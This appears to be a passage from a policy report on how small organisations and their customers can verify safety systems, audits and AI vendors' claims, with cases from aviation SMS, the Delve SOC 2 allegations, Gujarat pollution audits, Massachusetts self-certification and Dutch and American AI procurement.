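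The 2024 rule also requires less of the FAA at the outset than the voluntary programme did. Existing charter and tour operators must declare that they comply, but the FAA does not have to accept their SMS first. This avoids a queue of almost two thousand applications. However, an operator whose SMS exists only on paper can submit much the same declaration as one whose SMS works, and the FAA may not discover the difference until an inspector visits.

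### When one person does every job

Bruce Landsberg, then vice-chairman of the NTSB, had doubts about applying an SMS to very small operators. He thought that its four parts were fine but that the standard process broke down when one person held every job. In AIN's *Landsberg Sees Pitfalls in Applying SMS to Small Ops*, he asked how someone who is chief executive, pilot and director of safety could question his own decisions. He said people are "very poor self-evaluators" and was not persuaded that the FAA could solve this by scaling down a large airline's system.

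The FAA partly accepted the point and, in the final rule, exempted certain single-pilot operators from some of the requirements. This spares a pilot from pointless tasks such as holding a meeting alone, but it does not provide the second person Landsberg thought was missing.

He wanted an outside group to analyse data from the aircraft and look for patterns, such as unusual approaches or flights at the wrong altitude. The analysis could not cost thousands of dollars, he said, because the smallest operators do not have the margins for that. A mechanic might also spot signs of trouble. These suggestions fit the three crashes well, especially Bedford, where the evidence was in the recorder.

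Others at the NTSB thought small operators were making an SMS sound harder than it is. *Do You Understand the Risks to Your Operation?*, a set of slides on the Kauai crash by NTSB member Michael Graham, reduces an SMS to three questions: what the operator's risks are, how it knows, and whether it has dealt with them. A pilot working alone could answer the first from a template, but the second is much harder to answer without data or another person.

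Some evidence suggests that involving a second person improves safety. The NTSB cites air ambulance and police aviation operators that required a pilot and a second authorised person to agree on flight decisions. They had significantly better safety records than similar operators that did not. Operators with this policy may be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. The comparison also covers only one practice, not a whole SMS, but it does include operators that did not crash.

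### Why crash reports cannot show how well an SMS works

The FAA reviewed 215 accidents at charter and commuter operators from 2015 to 2019 and judged that an SMS could have mitigated 35 of them, all involving deaths or serious injuries. It made the same judgment about four of 33 air tour accidents. Neither the FAA's case for the rule nor the crash reports are based on a comparison of accident rates at small operators with and without an SMS. After a crash, it is much easier to see how a system might have caught the problem than to show that it would have. Island Express had a form, a manual and a training course that might each have caught the problem, but none did.

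Crash reports also leave out the successes, because when a pilot scores a flight as high-risk and the company cancels it, there is no crash to investigate. Some of the 150 flights that Island Express cancelled in 2019 might have crashed. For the same reason, the low risk scores in all three crashes do not prove that risk forms are useless. When a form works, the company cancels the most dangerous flights, so the remaining crashes will mostly involve flights with low scores.

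The NTSB pointed to a series of fatal crashes at charter operators without a fully implemented SMS under FAA oversight, but these crashes don't by themselves show that an SMS prevents accidents. In February 2022 more than 98% of charter and commuter operators had no FAA-accepted SMS, so nearly every crash would have involved an operator without one even if an SMS made no difference. To learn anything from the pattern, investigators would also need to know how many operators with the same weaknesses flew safely.

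Comparing accident rates directly would be better, but accidents are rare and few operators had joined the voluntary programme. If 1,940 operators have 215 accidents in five years, a group of 30 would average between three and four. If an SMS halved the risk, the group would average fewer than two, but an ordinary group of 30 would have one accident or none about 16% of the time by chance. A real comparison would be even harder because operators differ in how much they fly and where.

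A clean record is weak evidence of safety for a small operator, just as a year without errors is for a single clinic. Before the Kauai crash, Safari had carried about 351,000 passengers over 32 years without an accident on a tour, according to its president.

Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting skipped checks, which happen on nearly one business flight in five. If an SMS halved that rate, comparing a few hundred flights in each group could be enough to detect the change, although in practice they would need more because each crew tends to repeat its habits. Fewer skipped checks would not prove that fewer people die. But an operator can measure them every month from data that some aircraft already record, so it can find out that its pilots have stopped following the manual without waiting for a crash.

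## What kind of checking keeps self-reports and audits truthful?

Few small organisations have anything that records events automatically, as a flight recorder does. Their customers and regulators mostly rely on forms that the organisations fill in about themselves, or on reports from assessors they have hired. A reader usually cannot tell from a single form or report whether anyone did the checking it describes.

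### The Delve case

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, an American start-up, of producing security reports with no real checking behind them. Delve sells software that helps companies pass audits, mainly for SOC 2 reports, which a software vendor shows to business customers as evidence that it protects their data. The vendor describes its security measures, known as controls, and an independent accounting firm tests them and reports the results. In the fuller version, Type II, the firm tests how the controls worked over a period, which was three months for Delve's clients.

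A health centre that asks a vendor how secure its AI note-taker is may well get a SOC 2 report. The report is a form of shared assurance, since all the vendor's customers rely on the same auditor.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analysed 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at a former client who worked with staff from other clients. The same clumsy sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. This does not show that the reports were otherwise identical or that the sentence was false, since a copied sentence can still be true.

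A separate, more serious allegation from DeepDelver is that the auditor's tests and conclusions were identical in all 259 Type II reports in the leak. In every report, the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents, changes in key staff, or the deletion of departing customers' data, because the company had apparently had no incidents, no such staff changes, and no departing customers.

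Those answers should differ between companies. If 99% of companies go three months without a significant change in key staff, the chance that all 259 do is about 7%. If 90% do, the chance is less than one in a hundred billion. Copying is a far more likely explanation, and all 259 reports are missing the same verb, which also suggests copying.

But many of the leaked files were drafts, and copied text in a draft does not prove that the audit was false. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. It says Delve gives customers a draft to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report.

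Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was later more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits and halting any automation that touches the auditors' work. These steps don't settle who was right, because a company might take them after finding something badly wrong or just because its customers were frightened.

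| Question | DeepDelver alleges | Delve replies | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the audit results? | Delve did, before any auditor saw evidence | Independent auditors test the controls and issue every final report | Delve supplied draft reports |
| Why are the reports so alike? | Delve copied them from a master file | Companies adopt standard controls, so overlap is normal | Delve used templates |
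| Was the evidence real? | Clients could accept minutes of board meetings that never took place | The minutes were starting points for clients to edit | Delve supplied template minutes |
| How did the files get out? | Delve left a spreadsheet open to the public | An attacker bought the product under false pretences and took data | Somebody outside Delve obtained the spreadsheet |

The two accounts of the leak may both be right, since an employee could have exposed the spreadsheet by mistake and an outsider then copied it. The first row of the table matters most. If the auditors tested each company afresh, their final reports should differ from the drafts. DeepDelver compared drafts with published final reports and found that only the auditor's digital signature had been added. In its two statements, Delve does not explain why a draft prepared before the tests would already contain the results.

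The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company from its directory. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways". The Tech also reports that Delve's clients include firms that process Americans' health data.

According to compliancehub.wiki (2026), two plaintiffs filed an amended class action complaint in a federal court in Texas on 5 April 2026. It names Delve, the company behind LiteLLM (a free software library that many AI products use) and Mercor, an AI recruiting company. In late March, attackers had inserted malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, where it remained for about 40 minutes. Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. The plaintiffs allege that LiteLLM had obtained its security certificates through Delve, and that Delve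 had fabricated at least 494 reports.

These allegations were unproven when compliancehub.wiki described them that April, and no court had found any of the companies liable. The figure of 494 matches the number of SOC 2 reports in the leak, so the complaint probably rests on the same files rather than independently confirming what DeepDelver found. It is unclear whether an honest audit would have prevented the attack, which began with stolen credentials for publishing the software.

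Mercor used software from a Delve customer but was not one itself. Companies can thus depend on certified software while being far removed from the people who were supposed to test it. A clinic that buys an AI product built on a dozen such libraries is unlikely to know who audited any of them.

### How accountants look for copied audits

American accountants were worried about hurried SOC 2 audits before the Delve story broke. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy, published by their professional body, the AICPA, ran an article about how promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened the reports' credibility. In May the AICPA sent new guidance to peer reviewers, the accountants who examine other accounting firms' work. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the guidance and the reasons for it.

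The AICPA is concerned that some firms rely on outside software platforms and do not design each audit around the client's risks. The signs are identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. If a reviewer finds that a firm did this, the audits are "nonconforming", meaning the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects.

The guidance warns that one audit file often won't reveal this problem. A copied report can look excellent on its own. Reviewers should first ask how the firm uses outside platforms, whether it finishes audits implausibly fast, and whether it tailors them. If the answers are worrying, they might compare several audits by different partners, often about five, with one another and with the previous year's reports.

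A reviewer can catch a firm that copies nearly all of its reports by reading just five files. The reviewer needs at least two copies among them to notice the copying. If the firm copies half of its reports and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of that is 81%. If the firm copies only one report in five, perhaps those for its smallest clients, the chance drops to 26%. A reviewer who suspects this would do better to pick all five files from small clients.

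A firm with nonconforming audits may have to revise its quality system or pay an outsider to review its completed work. The AICPA also has experts repeat part of some peer reviews to check whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion. The AICPA says this has improved the work of both firms and reviewers.

Comparing texts will probably become less effective, because auditors who know that reviewers look for identical wording can ask a language model to write 259 different versions of the same untested conclusion. To find out whether a laptop has disk encryption, a reviewer has to check the laptop or see evidence that somebody else did.

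### Who pays the assessor

When clients choose and pay their own assessor, the assessor earns more by working quickly and keeps more clients by being lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) observes that clients choose and pay their auditors in markets as different as company accounts, food safety and timber. New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software also allows this arrangement.

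Standards can fall without bribery. A careful assessor might charge $10,000 and fail one client in five, while a careless one charges $2,000 and fails nobody. If the clients' customers accept either certificate, most clients will choose the careless assessor. The careful one then has to check less carefully or find other work.

DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve, if accurate, fits this pattern. The salesperson first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. For that price, Delve added a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay only $30 an hour for skilled security work. DeepDelver says the client got only an automated scan.

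The client behaved almost as badly. Its staff adopted policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them. They also kept quiet when Delve's software answered a customer's security questionnaire with claims about tests that had never happened. Some customers never opened the audit report, but others asked to see the penetration test itself, and the client lost several deals because it had nothing good to show them. An anonymous accuser has reasons to exaggerate, but this part of the story is somewhat easier to believe because it also makes the accuser's own employer look bad.

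Duflo and colleagues cite further evidence from a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

These examples suggest changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had enacted such a reform when they wrote, so they ran an experiment.

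### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced mandatory yearly environmental audits for the plants most likely to pollute. The experiment covered the plants in this group that hire private audit firms. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes pollution readings and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

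The rules look strict. Each four-person team must hold specified science and engineering degrees and requalify every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports, and can cut off the water and electricity of a plant that files no report.

Even so, before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the information in the reports was unreliable. Some said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and the plants' own figures suggested an average of about 24,000 rupees, roughly $500 at the same exchange rate. For most plants, that would not cover three visits with full sampling and laboratory tests, so auditors must often have skipped some measurements. The regulator did not trust the reports and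 barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment that included all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the usual one.

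| | Usual scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covers the measurements and a modest profit |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Normally nobody | An independent technical agency, after a random 20% of visits |
| What does accuracy earn? | Nothing extra | Higher pay, from the second year |

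The repeat measurements are called back-checks. The agency measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that one visit in five would get a back-check, but not which one. Near the end of the second year, the agency also made unannounced visits to a random sample of plants in the usual scheme so the researchers could compare the two groups. These visits did not affect anyone's pay.

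Under the usual scheme, auditors wrongly reported a plant as meeting the pollution standard 29% of the time. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, where a false reading might have attracted less attention than a very low one.

The reformed scheme cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, leaving roughly 6%. Under the usual scheme, the auditors' readings were also too low by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reform closed between 50% and 70% of that gap.

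The result also held within individual audit firms. Some firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more accurate readings at plants where the pool paid it than at plants that had hired it. This counts against the idea that the usual scheme simply attracted dishonest or incompetent auditors. It also suggests that further training would not have achieved much, because these auditors already knew how to take a reading.

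About six months after the last audits, an independent survey measured pollution at all the plants. Plants in the reformed scheme had cut theirs by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment therefore measured results at every level that matters for shared assurance, from what the auditors reported to how much the plants polluted. Few studies of audits, safety systems or templates measure this full range.

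### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested all the reforms together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Random assignment stopped plants from firing a strict auditor. The fixed fee removed the pressure to skip measurements, and may have made auditors more afraid of losing their licence. Back-checks let the regulator see who was cheating. The researchers also found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy in the second year helped further, but it is weaker than the main result because it did not come from randomisation.

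A consortium that wants the same benefit should copy the whole package, even if some of it turns out to be unnecessary. There is no evidence from Gujarat that random assignment, the cheapest part, would work without back-checks. A randomly assigned assessor on a fixed fee still saves money by skipping the visit.

The researchers also tested more frequent inspections in a second part of the experiment, which included other plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a fuller account for one of the study's funders, gives preliminary results. Recently retired staff of the regulator helped double inspections from about two to four per plant each year. The plants received more citations and threats of closure, but their pollution did not fall significantly.

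Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because an inspection is still several steps from a penalty. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.21 from the audit reform but not clearly different from it. The results show that doing more of the same checking may not change much, though they don't show that inspections are useless.

Gujarat's reform also depended on a regulator that could close a plant. A voluntary consortium of clinics can usually do no more than expel a member or tell the others, so honest reports may have less effect there than they did in Gujarat. It is also unclear how a consortium would fund its central pool, since Gujarat's came from money the researchers had raised. Membership fees could fill it, provided that members can't withhold them after a bad report.

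Back-checks might be easier with an AI note-taker than with a factory chimney, because a stored recording stays the same while pollution can change between visits. A second reviewer can mark the same 30 notes against the same recordings without knowing the first reviewer's scores. The clinic has to keep the recordings until the second review, with the patients' permission, and should arrange this with the vendor before the first test.

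Two careful reviewers will disagree about some notes. One may count a missing allergy as a serious error, while another may find the allergy elsewhere in the patient's record. A consortium should look for a pattern across clinics before it accuses anyone. An assessor who found fewer errors than the second reviewer at one clinic may have judged a few notes differently. If this happens at 12 of 15 clinics, the assessor is probably being lenient.

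Back-checks could cost quite little. In the earlier example, each of 100 clinics paid $12,000 for shared and local work. If a back-check costs $2,000, which is a guess, checking 20 clinics would cost $40,000, or $400 per member. That would raise each clinic's bill by about 3% and give the group some reason to trust the work it already pays for.

### Small polluters that report on themselves

A dry cleaner with two employees may not be able to afford an auditor. In the 1990s, Massachusetts developed a cheaper arrangement for trades such as dry cleaning, photo processing and printing. Under its Environmental Results Program, owners check their own premises and the state inspects a random sample. Other states later ran their own versions.

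For a state with 600 dry cleaners, it might go like this:

1. The state lists every dry cleaner it can find, including those that have never applied for a permit.
2. Inspectors visit a random sample and go through a fixed checklist. They might look for leaks in the cleaning machine and see whether the shop labels its drums of waste solvent. This baseline shows how the trade is doing before it gets any help.
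3. The state sends every shop a workbook that explains the rules in plain language.
4. Each owner goes through the workbook, answers the questions on a form and signs it, which makes the owner legally responsible for the answers. An owner who finds a violation can admit it and promise to fix it by a certain date.
5. Inspectors take the same checklist to a second random sample. They compare the results with the baseline, and each shop's form with what they find there.
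6. The state pursues owners who sent back a false form or none at all, and uses the other forms to decide which shops deserve an extra visit.

The workbook and form resemble Safer Food, Better Business, the British pack for small caterers, but the inspections add a measurement before and after. The fourth step also gives owners an honest alternative to ticking every box. On many forms, people can only claim compliance or admit to an offence, and most presumably claim compliance.

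The state can use the random visits to judge how far to trust the forms. Suppose 90% of owners certify that they label their waste drums, but inspectors find labels at only 36 of the 60 shops they visit, or 60%. That gap is much too large to be explained by an unlucky sample. Some owners may have lied, and others may have thought that "solvent" written on masking tape counted as a label. The state can fine the owners who lied, but it should probably rewrite the workbook to make clear what counts as a label.

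It is harder to show that the programme caused an improvement. If compliance rises from 50% to 70% between the two samples, the workbook may be the cause, but the worst shops may have closed in the meantime, or a new law may have forced owners to replace old machines. Inspectors who helped to write the workbook may also have marked more generously the second time.

A state can deal with some of this by sending the workbook to a random half of the shops first and to the rest a year later. If both groups improve equally in the first year, something other than the workbook is probably responsible. A consortium could do the same with a new note-taker protocol, since it probably lacks the staff to help all its members at once.

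States should also report results for each rule separately. An owner can label a drum in five minutes, but fixing a leaking machine may cost thousands of dollars. If the state combines everything into one score, many new labels could make the trade look much cleaner even though machines are still leaking.

### What 60 inspections can show

Sixty inspections may not sound like many for 600 shops, but they give a useful picture of the trade. If 30 of the 60 shops pass, the best estimate is that half of all the shops would. The margin of error at the usual 95% standard is

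1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where *p* is the share that pass, *n* is the number of shops inspected and *N* is the number in the trade. With *p* at 0.5, *n* at 60 and *N* at 600, this comes to 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 38% and 62%, which means that somewhere between about 230 and 370 shops would pass.

The last part of the formula accounts for the share of the trade that inspectors have already seen. It makes little difference in a large group and a lot in a small one:

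| Members | Inspected | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 60 | 13 points |
| 600 | 60 | 12 points |
| 600 | 185 | 6 points |
| 100 | 40 | 12 points |
| 100 | 20 | 20 points |

A large consortium can learn about its members by visiting a small share of them, since 60 visits give almost as precise a picture of 6,000 clinics as of 600. A consortium of 100 clinics would have to visit 40 of them to get the same precision. With only 20 visits, it can still tell whether nearly all of its clinics follow the protocol or hardly any do.

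Measuring a change takes more visits than measuring a single rate, because both samples have sampling error. If the state visited 60 shops before and a different 60 after, a rise from 50% to 60% could easily be chance. The state would need to see a difference of around 17 points to be fairly confident that anything had changed.

All of this depends on choosing the shops at random. Inspectors who visit the shops that neighbours complain about will find more violations but make the trade look worse than it is, while visiting only volunteers will make it look better. A state can do both random and targeted visits as long as it uses only the random ones to estimate the overall violation rate.

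Random inspections reveal much less about any particular shop than about the group as a whole. If half of the sample fails, a customer who picks one of the 540 uninspected shops has about an even chance of getting a bad one. Even if all 60 pass, the sample cannot rule out that about 27 of the others would fail, and it doesn't show which ones. A clinic should not use the consortium's good results on a random sample to tell patients that its own note-taker is safe, especially if nobody inspected that clinic.

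The sample may also do little to deter any one owner. With 60 inspections among 600 shops, an owner who files a false form has a 90% chance of avoiding a visit that round. If the fine is $5,000, the average penalty for lying is $500, well below the bill for an owner who needs $2,000 in repairs, and that owner might risk it. Many owners will be honest regardless, and the state could raise the fine or visit more often.

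An assessor who files many reports is more likely to face a back-check. A Gujarat audit team with 15 plants, all in the reformed scheme, would make 45 visits a year and could expect nine back-checks. If the team invented its readings on ten of those visits, there would be only about an 11% chance that none of the ten would be back-checked. Similarly, if a consortium has one assessor for 100 clinics and can afford only 20 back-checks a year, those checks will put more pressure on the assessor, who faces all 20, than on any single clinic, which will usually face none.

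## Can a consortium get from AI vendors what one small buyer cannot?

An assessor can find a fault in an AI product, but usually only the vendor can fix it, and a vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to change its software for one clinic or school. Dutch universities and American local governments have tried to get more from vendors by acting together. The Dutch group commissioned an assessment of one product and told its members not to use the product until it improved, while the American group wrote a common set of questions for every vendor. The Dutch group seems to have got further, though only with one product.

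### Dutch universities and Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. The paid version for education can also draw on an institution's internal documents and email, so it may handle a lot of personal data. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of such data. In a DPIA, an organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will prevent that.

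SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, arranged a shared DPIA for its members. According to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024), SURF did the work with the consultancy Privacy Company. It published the result jointly with SLM, the Ministry of Justice office that manages large software vendors for the central government. Computable reports that the 213-page document identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones.

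A public sector lead at Microsoft, de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, later listed the four subjects behind the high risks:

- How long Microsoft kept diagnostic data, which it uses to keep the service secure and working.
- What people received when they asked to see the data held about them.
- How open Microsoft was about the diagnostic and other service data it collected.
- Whether Copilot's answers contained wrong personal data.

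The last of these could do real harm, for instance if a manager relied on a generated summary that confused two employees. The Dutch government also had a contractual complaint. Its agreement with Microsoft allowed the company to handle personal data only on its customers' instructions. PONT Data&Privacy reports that, according to the DPIA, Microsoft was processing some data outside those instructions and was not transparent about it.

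In December 2024 SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for now. Members could comply by doing nothing, because staff and students needed their institution's permission to use the tool, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025). SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025) likewise concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot compliantly, but might be able to if talks with Microsoft, due to start in January 2025, went well. SURF promised to withdraw its advice if Microsoft dealt with the four risks, so Microsoft knew what to do to get the customers back.

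The DPIA recommended not using Copilot until Microsoft gave access to the diagnostic data it was processing. IBD (2025), the Dutch municipalities' information security service, narrowed this advice to uses that involve personal data, reasoning that a town could safely ask Copilot for a short text about a local event. It told municipalities not to use Copilot at all for especially sensitive personal data. The service adapted the shared advice well, because it changed one specific point and explained why.

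### What Microsoft changed

De Ranitz wrote that Microsoft had addressed all four concerns before its target date of 4 April 2025. But when Privacy Company reassessed the product for SURF, its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported two medium risks and nine low ones. A third assessment followed in 2026, and Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) gives Microsoft's account of it.

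| Subject | December 2024 | September 2025 | May 2026, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong personal data in answers | High | Medium | Medium |
| Retention of diagnostic data | High | Medium | Medium |
| Replies to people asking for their data | High | Low | Below medium |
| Openness about service data | High | Low | Below medium |

The Dutch apparently got Microsoft to be more open about its data retention period but not to shorten it. Part of the problem in the first assessment was that nobody outside Microsoft knew how long it kept the data. By September 2025 Privacy Company could report that the period was 18 months, which it called excessive. In May 2026 Kimmijser still gave 18 months as the maximum and argued that this complied with the law.

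Microsoft also added a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their work messages. Kimmijser says Microsoft developed the filter in dialogue with works councils around the world, so the Dutch can claim only part of the credit. Privacy Company was not fully satisfied with it. It wanted more information about Microsoft's filters and options for institutions to adjust them or turn them off. It was also still waiting for user interface improvements that Microsoft had promised.

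It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft would have done anyway, since it has other European customers and regulators to satisfy. But the timing supports the Dutch account. Microsoft wrote to SURF and SLM about their specific concerns, worked to a deadline, and had changed the product for reassessment within a year. A single college could hardly have paid for the first assessment, let alone got such a reply.

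### What each institution still had to do

Privacy Company's nine low ratings depended on institutions taking the recommended measures themselves. Institutions had to write a clear policy on generative AI, choose privacy-friendly settings (including blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine), decide which tasks were suitable, and monitor the quality of work produced with Copilot. A college that uses Copilot with the default settings therefore cannot rely on those ratings, even though it uses the same product that Privacy Company assessed.

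SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data. This would pool reports of rare errors, provided students know Copilot was involved and somebody forwards their complaints.

All this takes staff time. SLBdiensten surveyed its customers, Dutch schools, for *Onderzoek security- en governanceoplossingen en AI* (2026) and concluded that capacity and complexity were bigger bottlenecks than technology. The schools also wanted clear assessments and direction. A school with no spare staff could easily treat a shared DPIA as permission.

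Microsoft has some interest in that reading. In September 2025, SURF advised showing restraint and considering each use carefully. Microsoft headlined its May 2026 post with the claim that deployment in the public sector "remains possible". Both can be true, but a school manager who sees only Microsoft's headline is less likely to look for the Bing setting.

The assessment also left out risks other than privacy. SLM had started a separate assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, although the law did not require one for this service. SLM found the standard method poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant and paused the work while it looked for a better one. The privacy assessment also did not measure how well Copilot helps a teacher write feedback, which each institution would have to test on its own assignments.

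### When a vendor has a reason to give in

A vendor's choice can be put as a rough calculation. Let *N* be the number of buyers in the group, *r* the profit the vendor makes from each, *q* the share of them it expects to lose if it refuses a fix, and *F* the cost of the fix. The vendor has a financial reason to agree when

*N* × *r* × *q* > *F*.

Suppose a fix costs $500,000 and each college's business is worth $20,000 to the vendor. The vendor would rather lose one college than pay for the fix. If 100 colleges all threaten to leave, it stands to lose $2 million and should agree to the fix. But if it thinks only ten of them would actually leave, it stands to lose $200,000 and should refuse. The group needs the vendor to believe that more than 25 of its members would go without the product.

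The calculation leaves out profit from later years and from other customers who might want the same fix, both of which strengthen the buyers' position. It also leaves out any profit the vendor would lose by making the change, for instance if the vendor makes money from the data that buyers want it to delete.

Joint demand is therefore useful only to the extent that members will act on it. The Dutch were well placed because Copilot was a new add-on that a university could refuse while keeping Word, and nobody yet relied on it for their daily work. A hospital's threat to abandon its records system over one AI feature is much less convincing, since replacing the system could take years. This suggests that a consortium should bargain before its members start using a tool, and should ask then for the right to switch off individual AI features.

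The group also needs technical testing to know what to ask for and to tell whether the vendor has delivered it. If SURF had relied on Microsoft's April 2025 letter alone, it would have counted all four high risks as resolved. The second assessment showed that two of them needed more work.

### A coalition of American cities

The GovAI Coalition began with a problem much like the one health centres describe. In 2023, companies were reluctant to tell the city of San José, California, how their products handled privacy and data. Staff in other governments had the same trouble, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023. The coalition counted over 850 agencies by August 2025 and over 900 by April 2026, according to Andrews (2026) in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*.

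The GovAI Coalition produced a set of free documents in its first four months. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) explains them. The coalition has since revised the documents and added a collection of contracts.

| Instrument | What a member gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact sheet | 23 open questions for vendors, including on training data and performance | Get answers and judge them |
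| Vendor agreement | Ten contract terms, including on bias, human oversight and auditing | Negotiate and enforce them |
| AI policy and handbook | A draft policy for the council and a procedure for reviewing purchases | Adapt them and do the reviews |
| Incident response plan | A draft plan for events such as leaks or repeated errors | Name the people and follow the plan |
| Vendor registry | Completed fact sheets in one place | Follow up on the gaps |
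| Contract hub | Contracts that other public bodies have already made | Check that the terms and product fit |

In theory, the vendor agreement, the fact sheet and the registry reinforce one another. The agreement makes the fact sheet a contractual duty and requires vendors to keep it current. The registry saves vendors from answering the same questions for every city, and saves each city from asking them. *The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) reports that members at first struggled to get vendors to complete the fact sheet when they asked individually, and had more success as a group. It also reports that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, more than twice as much as the federal government.

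That figure overstates GovAI's bargaining power, because only a small part of the money is spent on AI and no one directs all of it. Early GovAI Coalition slides proposed that members adopt the fact sheet by majority vote and state publicly that they expected it from vendors, but left formal adoption by each agency optional. A vendor that declines to answer may therefore lose a sale in one city but still sell to others. In the calculation above, *N* is large but *q* may be close to zero.

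The contract hub saves work by letting members reuse existing contracts. According to Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*, members can use the contracts as models for their own or "piggyback" on them, which means buying on terms that another public body has already agreed. A town with no procurement lawyer can get terms it could not have negotiated. But because it joins after the negotiation, it puts no extra pressure on the vendor, and its terms lack anything the first buyer forgot to include.

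The first buyer's contract can leave out important terms. Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people between 2013 and 2015. The Federation of American Scientists, or FAS, notes that neither the original $52 million contract nor the $78 million contract for its replacement included meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. A state that reused either contract would have had the same gap. The GovAI vendor agreement covers several of these subjects, so a town could add it to a borrowed contract if the vendor agrees.

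### What vendors wrote on the fact sheet

GovAI hoped to have 200 completed fact sheets by March 2025. In August 2025, slides by the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported 50 or more. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 39 in October, including some that were not public. It also reports that hundreds of vendors have used the fact sheet, so many may have sent theirs straight to a city. Nobody seems to have counted how many vendors refused, so the response rate is unknown.

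Kuehnert and colleagues scored the 39 fact sheets from 1 to 3 on how much they disclosed. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 getting full marks. 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

The answers on performance were also poor. In 21 of the 39 fact sheets, vendors gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Other vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, but said little about how they got it. None had used a public dataset that would let a city check the figure or compare it with another product's.

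This is much like a clinic leaving sample text in a policy. GovAI's own review also mostly checks that vendors have answered the questions, and leaves each government, including towns with no AI specialist, to judge whether the answers are good.

Interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies help explain the results. Completed fact sheets go into a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried that competitors would read anything they disclosed, in the registry or through a public records request. Many had built their product on a large model from another company and did not know what data that company had used.

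GovAI could address the last of these problems by questioning the developer of a common underlying model once and attaching the answers to every fact sheet that needs them. Vendors suggested something similar, a standard set of options for the most widely used models. Secrecy is harder to deal with on a public form, but an independent tester can measure how often a product gets a parking question wrong without learning how the vendor built it.

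Changing the wording might help a little. GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* opens with a notice that the answers will go into the registry and may become public. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* copies the opening almost word for word but leaves out that notice. Vendors might answer the county more frankly, though public records law may still apply. Other buyers also can't use the answers if the county doesn't share them.

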